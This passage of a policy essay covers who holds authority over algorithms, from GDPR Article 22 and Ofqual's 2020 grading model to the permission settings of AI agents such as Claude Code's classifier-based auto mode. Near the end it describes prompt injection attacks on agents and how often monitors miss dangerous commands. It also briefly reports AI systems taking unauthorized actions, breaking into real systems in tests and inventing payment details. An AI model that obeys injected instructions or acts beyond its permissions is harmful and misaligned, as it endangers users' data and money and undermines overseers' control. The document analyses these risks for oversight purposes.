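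The member states agreed their negotiating position on October 21 (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). White's summary of its main changes to the GDPR, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, mentions none to Article 22. Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position. In June, a draft from its committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier draft had proposed (MLex, 2026, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*). By early December, the talks in Parliament had paused because of divisions within the EPP, its largest political group, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an article by Sweden's main business lobby, Svenskt Näringsliv. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form.

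### Whether human review works

Most of these laws are based on the assumption that adding a person makes an automated decision safer. Ben Green, an American researcher, disputed this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), in which he examined 41 oversight policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some stress that staff may depart from the algorithm, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that all of them depend on people recognising when an algorithm is wrong, and that research gives little reason to expect that they can.

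Some of the evidence comes from experiments by Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen, in which members of the public predicted what criminal defendants would do if released before trial. Participants who saw a risk score predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the score alone. They could not reliably tell how accurate the score or their own predictions were. The score also led them to raise their estimates of risk more for Black defendants than for white ones.

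Green's second objection is that a requirement for oversight can make a bad system easier to adopt. An agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by pointing out that an employee makes the final decision, and blame that employee if something goes wrong. Cigna's doctors signed every denial, and Australia added a manual step to Robodebt in 2017 without changing the arithmetic. Having a person involved would have helped keep both sets of decisions outside a rule about "solely" automated ones, at least on paper.

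There is also evidence that reviewers can help. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had made a risk tool display some wrong scores. They reported in 2020 that staff, who did not know about the fault, were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong. Michigan's fraud findings were also wrong less often when staff were involved than when MiDAS decided alone.

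Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether officials defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. They gave 1,345 Dutch civil servants the same advice, labelled as coming from one or the other, and found no sign that they did. The experiment took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made the officials unusually cautious. It also only compared the two sources, so the officials could have deferred too much to both.

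The difference between Green's experiments and the hotline may result from what the reviewers knew. The hotline staff had heard the caller's account and could look up family records, which gave them grounds to question a strange score. Green's participants saw a short description of each defendant and had little to add to a formula based on similar facts. If so, a law that requires a human reviewer will accomplish little unless the reviewer has separate information, enough time and the power to change the result.

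*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof and two other legal scholars, points out that people in automated systems have jobs other than correcting errors, such as treating those affected with dignity or taking responsibility. A claimant may reasonably want to explain her case to a person even if this rarely changes the result. That supports a right to be heard, but gives no reason to believe that a hearing makes decisions more accurate.

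Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the need for it, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and get approval from the public or its representatives. This process would be slow and expensive for a minor tool. It is easier to defend for a system like Robodebt, where a trial checking averaged debts against payslips would have cost very little compared with the eventual repayments. Green's claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems is hard to test, because nobody knows how many such systems agencies would have given up without the rules.

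### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers human oversight in more detail. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for assessing creditworthiness, eligibility for public benefits and job applications. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output), disregard or reverse their results, and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

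The Act also covers some decisions that Article 22 does not. If a decision based on a high-risk AI system's output significantly affects someone, that person can ask for an explanation of the system's role, even if an employee made the decision. Organisations that use such a system to make or help make decisions about people must tell them so.

These requirements answer part of Green's criticism by specifying the skills and powers an overseer needs. But they do not require an organisation to show by experiment that its overseers catch errors, and an employee with the right training and a working stop button may still be too busy to use it.

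Since February 2025, the EU has prohibited the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. AI may still support a human assessment that rests on objective facts about criminal activity. The French law of 1978 drew a similar distinction.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on May 7 to set new dates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on July 27. The amendment postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit and welfare, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

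## What triggers a withdrawal and whether it lasts

Article 22 and the AI Act limit an algorithm's authority in advance. More often, institutions have taken authority back from a system already in use, as Australia did with Robodebt and the FAA did with MCAS. Two studies have collected dozens of these reversals, including many that attracted little attention abroad.

### Two studies of cancelled systems

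*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identifies 61 cases in which public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand paused or cancelled automated systems. Between February and September 2020, the researchers asked experts for examples and searched news reports and official documents. They studied 12 of the cases in depth and interviewed 23 people.

Public bodies had put only 31 of the 61 systems into use before cancelling them. Another 18 cases were bans or pauses imposed in advance, many on facial recognition, and the remaining 12 ended during development or after a trial. In about half of the cases, therefore, the algorithm never had authority or had it only briefly in a trial.

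The researchers recorded every factor that seemed to contribute to a cancellation, so one case can count towards several rows.

| Factor | Cases out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Official doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Official concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
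| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |

The 19 cases classed as "legal action" include nine bans passed by city councils and ten legal challenges, eight of which succeeded.

Doubts about effectiveness were often doubts about value for money, and they could lead to withdrawal without a scandal or a lawsuit. Bristol's council stopped using a score that sorted benefit claims by risk because it saved staff less work than expected. The London borough of Hackney ended a trial of software for identifying families in difficulty because the data were too limited to produce useful results.

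The figure for media investigations is harder to interpret because Redden and colleagues often could not tell whether press coverage had changed a decision, and they found some of their cases by searching the press. Of the 31 systems already in use, 17 had faced critical coverage and 18 ended because of an official review or a legal challenge.

For their study of 40 campaigns, Johnson and colleagues searched three databases of AI incidents, consulted activists and researchers, and built a timeline for each case. Sixteen of the algorithms were still in use, so the researchers could compare campaigns that had succeeded with those that had not, which a list of cancelled systems doesn't allow.

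Owners chose to withdraw most of the 24 abandoned algorithms. Whenever a court or regulator had to force the decision, it took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut disabled people's care budgets, and their lawyers put in 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts before winning a settlement.

Consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that governments used on people who might not know the systems existed. An American charity for people with eating disorders shut down its chatbot, Tessa, two days after screenshots of it giving dieting advice spread online. Stand-alone products like Tessa were also easier to drop than algorithms that other work depended on. When a court struck down Arkansas's home-care algorithm, officials had to train human assessors quickly.

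Johnson and colleagues also found that algorithms were withdrawn faster when criticism was highly visible. This is plausible, but they chose cases with plenty of public documentation, which favours campaigns that attracted attention. An agency that quietly dropped a tool after an internal complaint would probably not appear in their study.

### How long systems lasted

Redden and colleagues give start and end years for most of their 12 detailed case studies. Eight remain after excluding trials and systems that never went into service.

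| System | In use | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid Safety Feedback, which predicted child abuse in Illinois | 2015–2017 | 2 |
| MiDAS fraud findings in Michigan | 2013–2015 | 2 |
| Robodebt in Australia | 2016–2019 | 3 |
| HART, which helped Durham police choose offenders for rehabilitation | 2016–2020 | 4 |
| SyRI in the Netherlands | 2014–2020 | 6 |
| LASER, a crime prediction programme in Los Angeles | 2011–2018 | 7 |
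| Risk scores for benefit claims in several British councils | 2013–2020 | 7 |
| PredPol, crime prediction software in Los Angeles | 2009–2020 | 11 |

The median is five years, the midpoint between four and six. It is fairly sensitive to what counts as one system. The British row combines several councils that started and stopped at different times, and without it the median falls to four. Some dates are also uncertain. Johnson and colleagues date Los Angeles's use of PredPol from 2011 to 2019, but using those dates doesn't change the median.

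The median of five years covers only systems that were cancelled, so it doesn't measure how likely cancellation was. If governments cancelled eight systems, the table and the median could be the same whether they had introduced ten or 800, but the share cancelled would be 80% in the first case and 1% in the second. Solving this problem, known as selection on the outcome, would require a list of every system that governments introduced, including the ones still running. Few governments kept such a list, as Redden and colleagues found when they tried to identify systems in use.

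The median may also be wrong as an estimate of how long cancelled systems last. The search ended in September 2020, so a system introduced in 2016 could appear only if it was cancelled within about four years, which makes the median too short. But the researchers would easily have missed tools that an agency tried for a few months and dropped without an announcement, and leaving those out raises the median.

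### England's 2020 exam grades

One of the fastest reversals took four days. In March 2020, because of the pandemic, the British government cancelled that summer's school exams, including the A levels that most English applicants need for a university place. Ministers wanted calculated grades instead, with about the same spread as in other years, and the exams regulator, Ofqual, had to find a method.

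Teachers estimated the grade each student would have earned and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains why the regulator didn't use the estimates alone. The estimates would have raised the share of A levels graded A*, the top grade, from 7.7% to 13.9%, and the share graded B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so a student's grade would have depended partly on how generous the school was.

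The model that Ofqual chose worked in three steps.

1. The exam boards took the spread of grades that a school had achieved in a subject in previous years.
2. They moved it up or down if the current students had better or worse earlier results than their predecessors.
3. They laid the teachers' ranking over this spread and gave out the grades from the top down.

After a consultation, Ofqual decided that the model would give more weight to a school's past results than to its teachers' estimates, and would ignore any upward trend in those results. The estimates counted for more where a school had fewer than about 15 students in a subject, because no statistical model could reliably predict results for such small groups.

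Suppose a school has 20 chemistry students whose earlier results are similar to those of previous years.

| Grade | Teachers' estimates | Grades under the model |
|---|---|---|
| A* | 5 | 2 |
| A | 7 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 8 |
| C | 2 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 2 |

The two students at the top of the ranking get an A*, the next four get an A, and so on. Fifteen of the 20 get one grade lower than their teachers estimated. Teachers estimated a C for each of the last two students, but both get a D because about a tenth of the school's past chemistry students did.

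In this example every final grade is within one grade of the estimate, although three quarters of the students have lost a grade. Ofqual reported that 96.4% of actual grades were within one grade of the teachers' estimates, but Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review* reports that the model lowered almost 40% of teachers' assessments in England by at least one grade. The second figure angered students, who could lose a university place by dropping a single grade.

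Ofqual had tested the method on 2019 results. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, it put more than 90% of students within one grade of their true result, which Ofqual considered broadly comparable to the consistency of ordinary marking. But an average is little guide to how the method treated an exceptional student at a school with poor past results. Such a student could not get an A* if nobody at the school had earned one before and the adjustment for earlier results was small.

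The results came out on August 13. Students protested in the streets, and Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology and rights, threatened to sue. The decision to award teachers' grades instead came on August 17 (Ofqual, *Letter to Heads of Centre*, 2020). According to the Royal Statistical Society's *RSS secures review of exam grading algorithm*, "significant inconsistencies" in the results had forced Ofqual to abandon the model. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had used similar methods, also reissued their grades.

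The model was only partly withdrawn. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) shows that students received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade, so the model could still raise a grade but no longer lower one.

Many people believed that the model had penalised poorer students. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), a review of all four countries' methods, considers this belief a key cause of the anger, although the regulators' analyses had not found that gaps between groups widened. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) shows that the model changed the estimates of better-off students more at the top grades and those of poorer students more at the lower grades. The 2021 review also found that officials had looked at few individual results before publishing them, and had expected appeals to deal with any problems.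 Australia and Michigan had also relied on individual objections, but in England the objections all arrived in the same week.

The government chose teachers' estimates without showing that they were more accurate than the algorithm's grades, and Ofqual had just documented how generous the estimates were. When the pandemic disrupted exams again in 2021, the education secretary promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms". The Office for Statistics Regulation worried that other public bodies would avoid useful models for fear of a similar backlash.

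### Oregon's child welfare tool

Oregon also withdrew an algorithm quickly, but far fewer people were involved. Its Department of Human Services had used the tool to help staff decide which reports of child mistreatment to investigate. Oregon had modelled it on the one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and had piloted it for four years when the Associated Press reported in 2022 that such tools could worsen racial disparities. Ron Wyden, a US senator for Oregon, contacted the department with questions. Two weeks after the story, according to Johnson and colleagues, the department decided to stop using the tool.

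Oregon reversed course two weeks after the news story, but four years after the pilot began. In England those two intervals were almost the same, because students learned how the model had affected them as soon as it was applied. A family in Oregon would have known that an investigator had visited, but probably not that a score had contributed to the visit.

The department could also stop using the tool easily, because it only advised staff, who could keep screening calls without it. Allegheny County faced the same criticism but kept using its own tool, so the news story alone does not explain Oregon's decision.

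### Predictive policing after the cancellations

Predictive policing software estimates where crimes are likely to happen or who is likely to commit them, to help police decide where to send patrols. It is a useful test of whether withdrawals last because several police forces bought the same product and then dropped it.

Los Angeles police ran two such programmes, LASER and PredPol. LASER began in 2011, and the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition campaigned for an official review of it. The police suspended LASER in August 2018 but did not tell the public until the following spring, after the department's inspector general had criticised its weak oversight and inconsistent criteria. They gave up PredPol in April 2020. The police chief blamed its cost when the pandemic had strained the budget, while the coalition credited its own campaign. Both explanations may be right, since the long controversy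 would have made the contract easier to cut.

The company that sold PredPol stayed in business after Palo Alto and another customer dropped the software. Johnson and colleagues report that public records showed contracts with dozens of other American cities, many previously undisclosed. The company renamed itself Geolitica and replaced its slogan, "The Predictive Policing Company", with one about community policing. In 2023 SoundThinking, which makes a gunshot detection system, acquired some of Geolitica's technology and kept versions of the prediction software running.

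Other institutions replaced one algorithm with another. Kent's police dropped PredPol in 2018 after five years and considered building their own system. They thought PredPol was good at predicting where crime was likely, but found it hard to show that this had reduced crime, and they didn't want to keep paying a licence fee. Courts in Spokane, Washington, abandoned a troublesome risk score for pretrial release decisions and adopted the simpler Public Safety Assessment. Toronto's police chief ordered officers to stop using Clearview AI's facial recognition in 2020, but the force had already bought a similar system from another company. Redden and colleagues count all three as cancellations, which is correct for the products but misleading about whether algorithms lost authority.

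Formal bans should be harder to reverse, though cities have tended to pass them after they stopped using the software. Santa Cruz in California, an early adopter, stopped using predictive policing in 2017 and banned it in June 2020. Pittsburgh paused its programme in December 2019 and banned the practice in September 2020. The bans made it harder for a later police chief to buy a new system. Pittsburgh's mayor still suggested using the same predictions to decide where to send social workers.

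Neither study followed these police forces long enough to show how many resumed predictive policing. The counts of abandoned systems also need careful reading, because Johnson and colleagues count an algorithm used in many places as abandoned if at least one place dropped it. Their 24 therefore include PredPol, which kept its authority in other cities.

### The algorithmic imprint

An algorithm can go on affecting people after an institution stops using it, through the data systems, working practices and expectations that remain. Johnson and colleagues call these the algorithmic imprint, a term they take from Upol Ehsan and colleagues.

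Suppose a council uses a score for five years to choose which families its social workers visit, then stops using it. Its files contain five years of notes about the families with high scores and very little about anyone else. A social worker who checks the files before deciding whom to visit will find more grounds for concern about the high-scoring families, and any new model trained on the files will also rate those families as more concerning.

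An algorithm's old decisions can also stay in force. In most of the cases where an organisation dropped an algorithm after using it, Johnson and colleagues found no sign that the organisation had reconsidered the results. Employers did not look again at applicants the software had rejected, and Oregon did not reopen the child welfare investigations it had closed, though Michigan did review its fraud findings.

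Institutions could most easily correct every affected decision when they could identify everyone affected and had replacement decisions ready. England reissued its grades all at once. Idaho's settlement guaranteed people their original care budgets. Arkansas, by contrast, paid $460,000 to three people who had sued over cuts to their care, but hundreds of others with similar cuts received no compensation.

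### Comparing the main cases

The table below lists 12 cases, including credit scoring, which kept its authority. Years are counted from the start of use to the first withdrawal. Robodebt's figure is four years rather than three because the scheme began in 2015, a year before its online system.

| Case and start | Authority | Fault or complaint | Trigger | Years | Withdrawal | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
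| Illinois parole table (1933) | Advised the parole board | Modest accuracy | End of parole release | About 45 | Abolition | Fixed sentences |
| American credit scores (1958) | Binding or advisory, depending on the loan | Refusal of many good borrowers | None | – | None | Duty to give reasons |
| Federal sentencing guidelines (1987) | Bound judges | Judges found key facts without a jury | Supreme Court ruling | 17 | Demotion to advice | Judges still calculate the range |
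| Trading programs before the 2010 crash | Acted alone | Sold regardless of price | Flash crash | No single start | Restriction | Automatic pauses and price bands |
| PredPol in Los Angeles (2009 or 2011) | Advised police on patrols | Focus on poor and minority areas | Budget pressure after a campaign | 8 to 11 | Abolition | Use in other cities |
| MiDAS (2013) | Binding unless the accused objected | Treated silence as fraud | Federal lawsuit | 2 | Restriction | Staff took part in fraud decisions |
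| SyRI (2014) | Advised on whom to investigate | Secret model, broad use of data | Court ruling | 6 | Abolition | Plans for a new instrument |
| Robodebt (2015) | Binding unless the person disproved it | Averaged annual income | Court cases and a legal opinion | 4 | Abolition | Wage data from each payday |
| MCAS (2017) | Could overpower the pilot | Relied on one sensor | Second crash | 2 | Suspension, then restriction | Flights resumed under tighter limits |
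| Oregon's child welfare tool (2018) | Advised staff | Possible racial bias | News story | 4 | Abolition | Staff screened calls without it |
| England's exam grades (2020) | Binding unless appealed | Tied students to their school's past | Protests | 4 days | Abolition | The higher of two grades |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check (2023) | Advised on whom to investigate | Bias in the pilot | The city's own test | Under 1 | Abolition | Caseworkers' judgement |

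With only 12 cases, each included because it illustrates something, the table is better at ruling out simple explanations than at proving one.

The number of mistakes an algorithm makes doesn't fully explain whether institutions drop it. Michigan let MiDAS go on making fraud findings for almost two years, although most of the findings the state later reviewed were wrong. England gave up its exam model within days, although Ofqual thought it was about as consistent as ordinary marking. The U.S. Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines advisory without deciding whether they led to good sentences.

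Still, doubts about effectiveness were the most common factor in Redden and colleagues' study. The two findings are compatible if institutions respond to errors mainly when they bear the losses themselves. Bristol had a reason to stop because it was paying for a score that didn't save its staff enough work, while Michigan collected penalties from the people it wrongly accused. Independent checks can also lead to a withdrawal. In 2018, Sweden switched off an automated system for policing unemployment benefits after a review found that 10–15% of its decisions were wrong, a much lower error rate than Michigan's.

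Visibility better explains how quickly authority is withdrawn. A plane crash, a collapse in share prices and a morning of bad exam results all led to action within weeks or days. But Robodebt lasted almost three years after the press began reporting complaints about it. Hidden systems can also lose their authority, as LASER did months before the public heard about it.

Withdrawal is easier when the people harmed can find one another. English students received their results on the same day and already knew others in the same position, whereas borrowers refused a loan usually don't know anyone else who was refused. Teachers in Houston had a union, which sued over a secret formula that the school district used to evaluate them. The district dropped the formula in 2016, six years after adopting it. Organising was not enough by itself in Australia, where people set up a campaign called Not My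 Debt to share their experiences of Robodebt, but the scheme continued until lawyers took individual cases to the Federal Court.

Legal grounds seem to matter most when the institution benefits from the system and wants to keep it. Courts or lawsuits triggered the withdrawals of Robodebt, MiDAS and SyRI, while Oregon and Amsterdam stopped using their systems without a ruling. The legal defect isn't always the fault that did the most harm, as the sentencing guidelines show. Law also doesn't always weaken an algorithm; American credit scoring is a counterexample.

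The available fallback better explains what form a withdrawal takes. Amsterdam had caseworkers, Oregon had staff answering the phones, and England already had more than five million grade estimates from teachers on file. All three could abolish the algorithm and carry on the next day. MCAS, trading programs and credit scores had no attractive replacement, and all stayed in use under new conditions.

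The institution also has to be willing to pay for the fallback. Australia could at any time have gone back to having staff investigate each debt, but it would have given up most of the savings it expected from Robodebt.

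## How much authority AI agents hold now

Each system in those 12 cases did one kind of job, so its authority is fairly easy to describe. An AI agent might read email, run software, fill in forms and spend money during a single task, and it can have a different amount of authority for each of these actions.

### How owners set an agent's permissions

The owner of an AI agent, such as a shop that uses one to deal with customers whose parcels are late, controls the agent mainly by choosing which accounts and tools it can use, how much it can spend, which actions need approval and how long it runs unattended.

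| Task | The shop's setting | Step on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Order history | The agent looks up the order and shows it to an employee. | Informs |
| Refunds above $50 | The agent drafts the refund, and an employee must confirm it. | Recommends |
| Replacement parcels | The parcel leaves at five o'clock unless an employee cancels it. | Acts unless vetoed |
| Refunds up to $50 | The agent pays, and the manager gets a list the next morning. | Acts and reports |
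| Answers to questions | The agent sends them, and nobody at the shop reads them. | Acts alone |

This one agent occupies all five steps. The shop needs to cap the daily total of its refunds as well as the size of each one, because the agent could pay 1,000 refunds of $40 overnight and lose the shop $40,000 without breaking the $50 rule. Knight Capital had a similar cap on its total but no automatic way to enforce it.

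Restricting an agent's access is a firmer control than giving it instructions. An agent that can't log in to a shop's bank account is unlikely to empty it, while one that can log in but has been told to leave the account alone might misread the instructions or find a reason to ignore them. Long unattended runs weaken other controls too, because an agent whose report nobody reads until morning has effectively acted alone all night.

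### When people approve every action

Much of the public evidence about these permissions comes from Claude Code, a programming agent that the American AI company Anthropic built on its Claude models. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before each action, such as running a command or changing a file, which placed it at "recommends" on the scale of authority.

Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for a whole task, which suggests that they examined plans more carefully than single commands. The high approval rate could also mean that the requests were sensible.

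Anthropic also paid for a more direct test. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Mackworth's volunteers showed a similar decline when they watched a dial in the 1940s.

The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, so real users may be more careful. But many real users had stopped checking altogether. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Almost half of active users of the command-line version had written standing permissions for some commands, and many of these permissions were broad enough to allow nearly anything.

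### When a program does the approving

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes an alternative called auto mode, which the company first offered as an optional preview for business teams. On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most paid plans.

1. The agent proposes an action, and any specific rules the user has written apply first.
2. A separate program, called a classifier, checks the action. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed at something outside the user's own systems.
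3. If the classifier allows the action, it goes ahead without the user.
4. If the classifier blocks it, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

This moves the agent from "recommends" to roughly "acts and reports", and a program, rather than a person, now vetoes actions. The last step automatically withdraws a little of the agent's authority, which few of the older systems did.

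The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped 6 that the classifier had allowed, so having both check every command would have raised the total only to 943. A person who saw just a few doubtful cases each day might contribute more.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of approving requests, but points out that the classifier would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He wants independent confirmation of the company's results. He worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file that it reads. For example, a software package might contain instructions to download a second package before running a test, and the second package might steal the user's data. He doubts that any version of auto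 mode could prevent this.

Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injection attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. On average, only 0.09% succeeded against the same models with permission checks bypassed, so the models' own resistance explains nearly all of the result. In the same test, 5.83% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its automatic review switched on. OpenAI has since updated the review.

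Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in auto mode, since business customers who use it submit about 25% more code changes. Still, the experiment is credible evidence that routine approval gave little protection.

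In late October Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps. Organisations can turn it off for their staff, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What users did before the default changed

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was still the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent proceed without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

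Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign that these users were still monitoring the agent but had stopped approving each step. They may also have been giving it harder work, which would need more correction.

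The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in roughly three months. The increase continued steadily between model releases, so it probably came from people giving existing models longer tasks as well as from better models. Within Anthropic, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

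The same study covered agents that Anthropic's customers had built for themselves, using a sample of 998,481 actions.

| Measure | Share of actions |
|---|---|
| Agent appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted access | 80% |
| A person appeared to be involved in some way | 73% |
| Action appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer | 0.8% |
| Action was part of software engineering | Nearly 50% |

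The 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 irreversible actions in this sample alone. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where mistakes are probably harder to notice. Claude itself classified the actions, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the records by hand. Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests, and some agents that seemed to act independently may have had human reviewers Anthropic couldn't see.

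### What people say they want

The survey by Wheeler and colleagues, in which many American adults wanted to keep the final decision, also found large differences between tasks. People were more willing to delegate communication and travel than professional work or physical and mental health. They were also more willing if they trusted the agent or expected to save money. Privacy worries did not predict reluctance once the researchers accounted for other factors.

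Workers seem to have similar preferences. Wheeler and colleagues cite an audit of 844 tasks in 104 American occupations, in which workers most often wanted an equal partnership with an agent. For nearly half the tasks, they wanted more human control than experts thought technically necessary.

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared such preferences with results in an experiment. In groups of three, 243 people played three bargaining games, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Each game offered a different form of help from the same AI model. An adviser suggested trades, a coach commented on the player's own proposal, and a delegate made the trade for the player. Players could always act without the help.

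Among participants, 44% liked the adviser best and only 19% liked the delegate best. But only access to the delegate significantly increased the groups' total gains. Players with the adviser or coach often changed or rejected the AI's proposals and returned to the sort of trades people made without help. The delegate also raised the gains of players who weren't using it by 21.6%.

The experiment shows a disadvantage of keeping control when the AI is better at the task. It used a game with a clear score and a model that outperformed people, so the disadvantage may not exist in a negotiation where people disagree about what a good outcome is.

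Configuration files are closer to behaviour, since someone has made the effort to write them. In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) studied "skills" that programmers had published on the code-sharing site GitHub. A skill is a file that gives an agent instructions for a particular task. They started with about 3.8 million files, kept the 887,568 that described work in enough detail, and compared them with 17,951 descriptions of tasks from 748 occupations.

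Among occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, the better-paid ones matched the published skills more closely, but the pattern reversed among those that require a master's degree or more. This may be because the tasks are harder to write down in advance, or because senior professionals have more freedom to decide whether to automate their work.

The files don't record agents' permissions. A skill for handling refunds looks the same whether the agent pays the customer or leaves a draft for an employee. Most people who publish these files are also technically skilled early adopters, so the results can't show how much authority ordinary users give agents.

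Surveyed adults want a person to keep the final decision, while Claude Code's users routinely approve whatever the agent asks to do and often stop it from asking. This suggests that people's stated wish for oversight doesn't reliably predict how much they will check once requests become frequent. The figures don't prove that anyone acts against their own wishes, because they cover different groups of people doing different tasks.

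### Authority in four fields

Programmers have given agents the most freedom over individual steps, but often still decide whether to accept the finished work. Adobe uses agents in auto mode to build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries. Its engineers receive the result as a pull request, a proposed change that someone must accept before it takes effect. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, agents run research experiments overnight and return their changes for review in the morning.

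That final review gets harder as the work grows. Agents now rewrite existing programs on such a large scale that nobody can read all the new code closely. The reviewer has to rely largely on automated tests, so whoever wrote the tests has much of the real authority.

When an agent makes a payment, its owner has less opportunity to review the result, because the money has already gone. Wheeler and colleagues describe a trial in which an agent ran a small shop for a month. The agent invented payment details, priced goods below cost and gave unjustified discounts to customers who asked for them. To handle this risk, a payment standard that Google announced in September 2025 has shoppers who are present approve the exact basket and price. Shoppers who want the agent to buy something later sign conditions in advance, such as a maximum price, and the agent can then buy within them.

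In medicine, an AI agent's authority tends to depend on whether it approves or denies a request. In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which software from the company Doctronic could renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one. The trial excluded drugs with a high risk of abuse, and doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The software had to pass uncertain cases to a doctor.

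Since January 2025, health insurers in California may use AI to help assess a claim, but only a licensed clinician may deny care as medically unnecessary. The federal Medicare programme set a similar condition when it began testing AI-assisted authorisation in six states in January 2026. These rules keep formal authority over refusals with a clinician, but they would not have prevented the denials ProPublica described at Cigna, where a doctor signed each one.

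People also dispute how much authority AI holds in military targeting, where the stakes are far higher. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, citing unnamed intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants, called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts examined each target independently.

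Lavender produced scores and wasn't an agent, but the dispute would be much the same if it had been one. Both accounts describe a person approving the strike, but they differ on whether that person decided anything. American military policy leaves room for similar disputes because it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force without specifying how long a person must spend or what they must check.

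### What governments have done

The laws most likely to limit agents were mostly written for other software. For example, Europe's Article 22 and Britain's looser rule apply to decisions about people whether an agent or a fixed formula makes them. In November 2026 the British government called for humans to keep control of AI, but this was a principle rather than a rule and did not by itself change what any agent may do.

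Some AI companies have also asked for coordination, including Anthropic, whose *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) supports a lawful, verifiable way for the industry to slow down together. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were slowing or pausing some releases and training, but that neither was stopping.

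### Withdrawals in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented withdrawals are ones that companies imposed on their own systems.

| What changed | Trigger | Kind of withdrawal | Did the authority return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna's customer service assistant, 2025 | Management's concern about quality | Restriction | The assistant stayed, with people available again |
| Anthropic's hacking tests on unreleased models, summer 2026 | Discovery of break-ins to real systems | Suspension | Yes, by August 31, with new controls |
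| Anthropic's riskier training tasks, summer 2026 | The same discovery | Suspension | Mostly, though some were still paused on August 31 |
| Live internet access in Anthropic's internal evaluations, October 2026 | Unintended actions on real websites | Suspension | Only when monitoring can reliably detect such behaviour |

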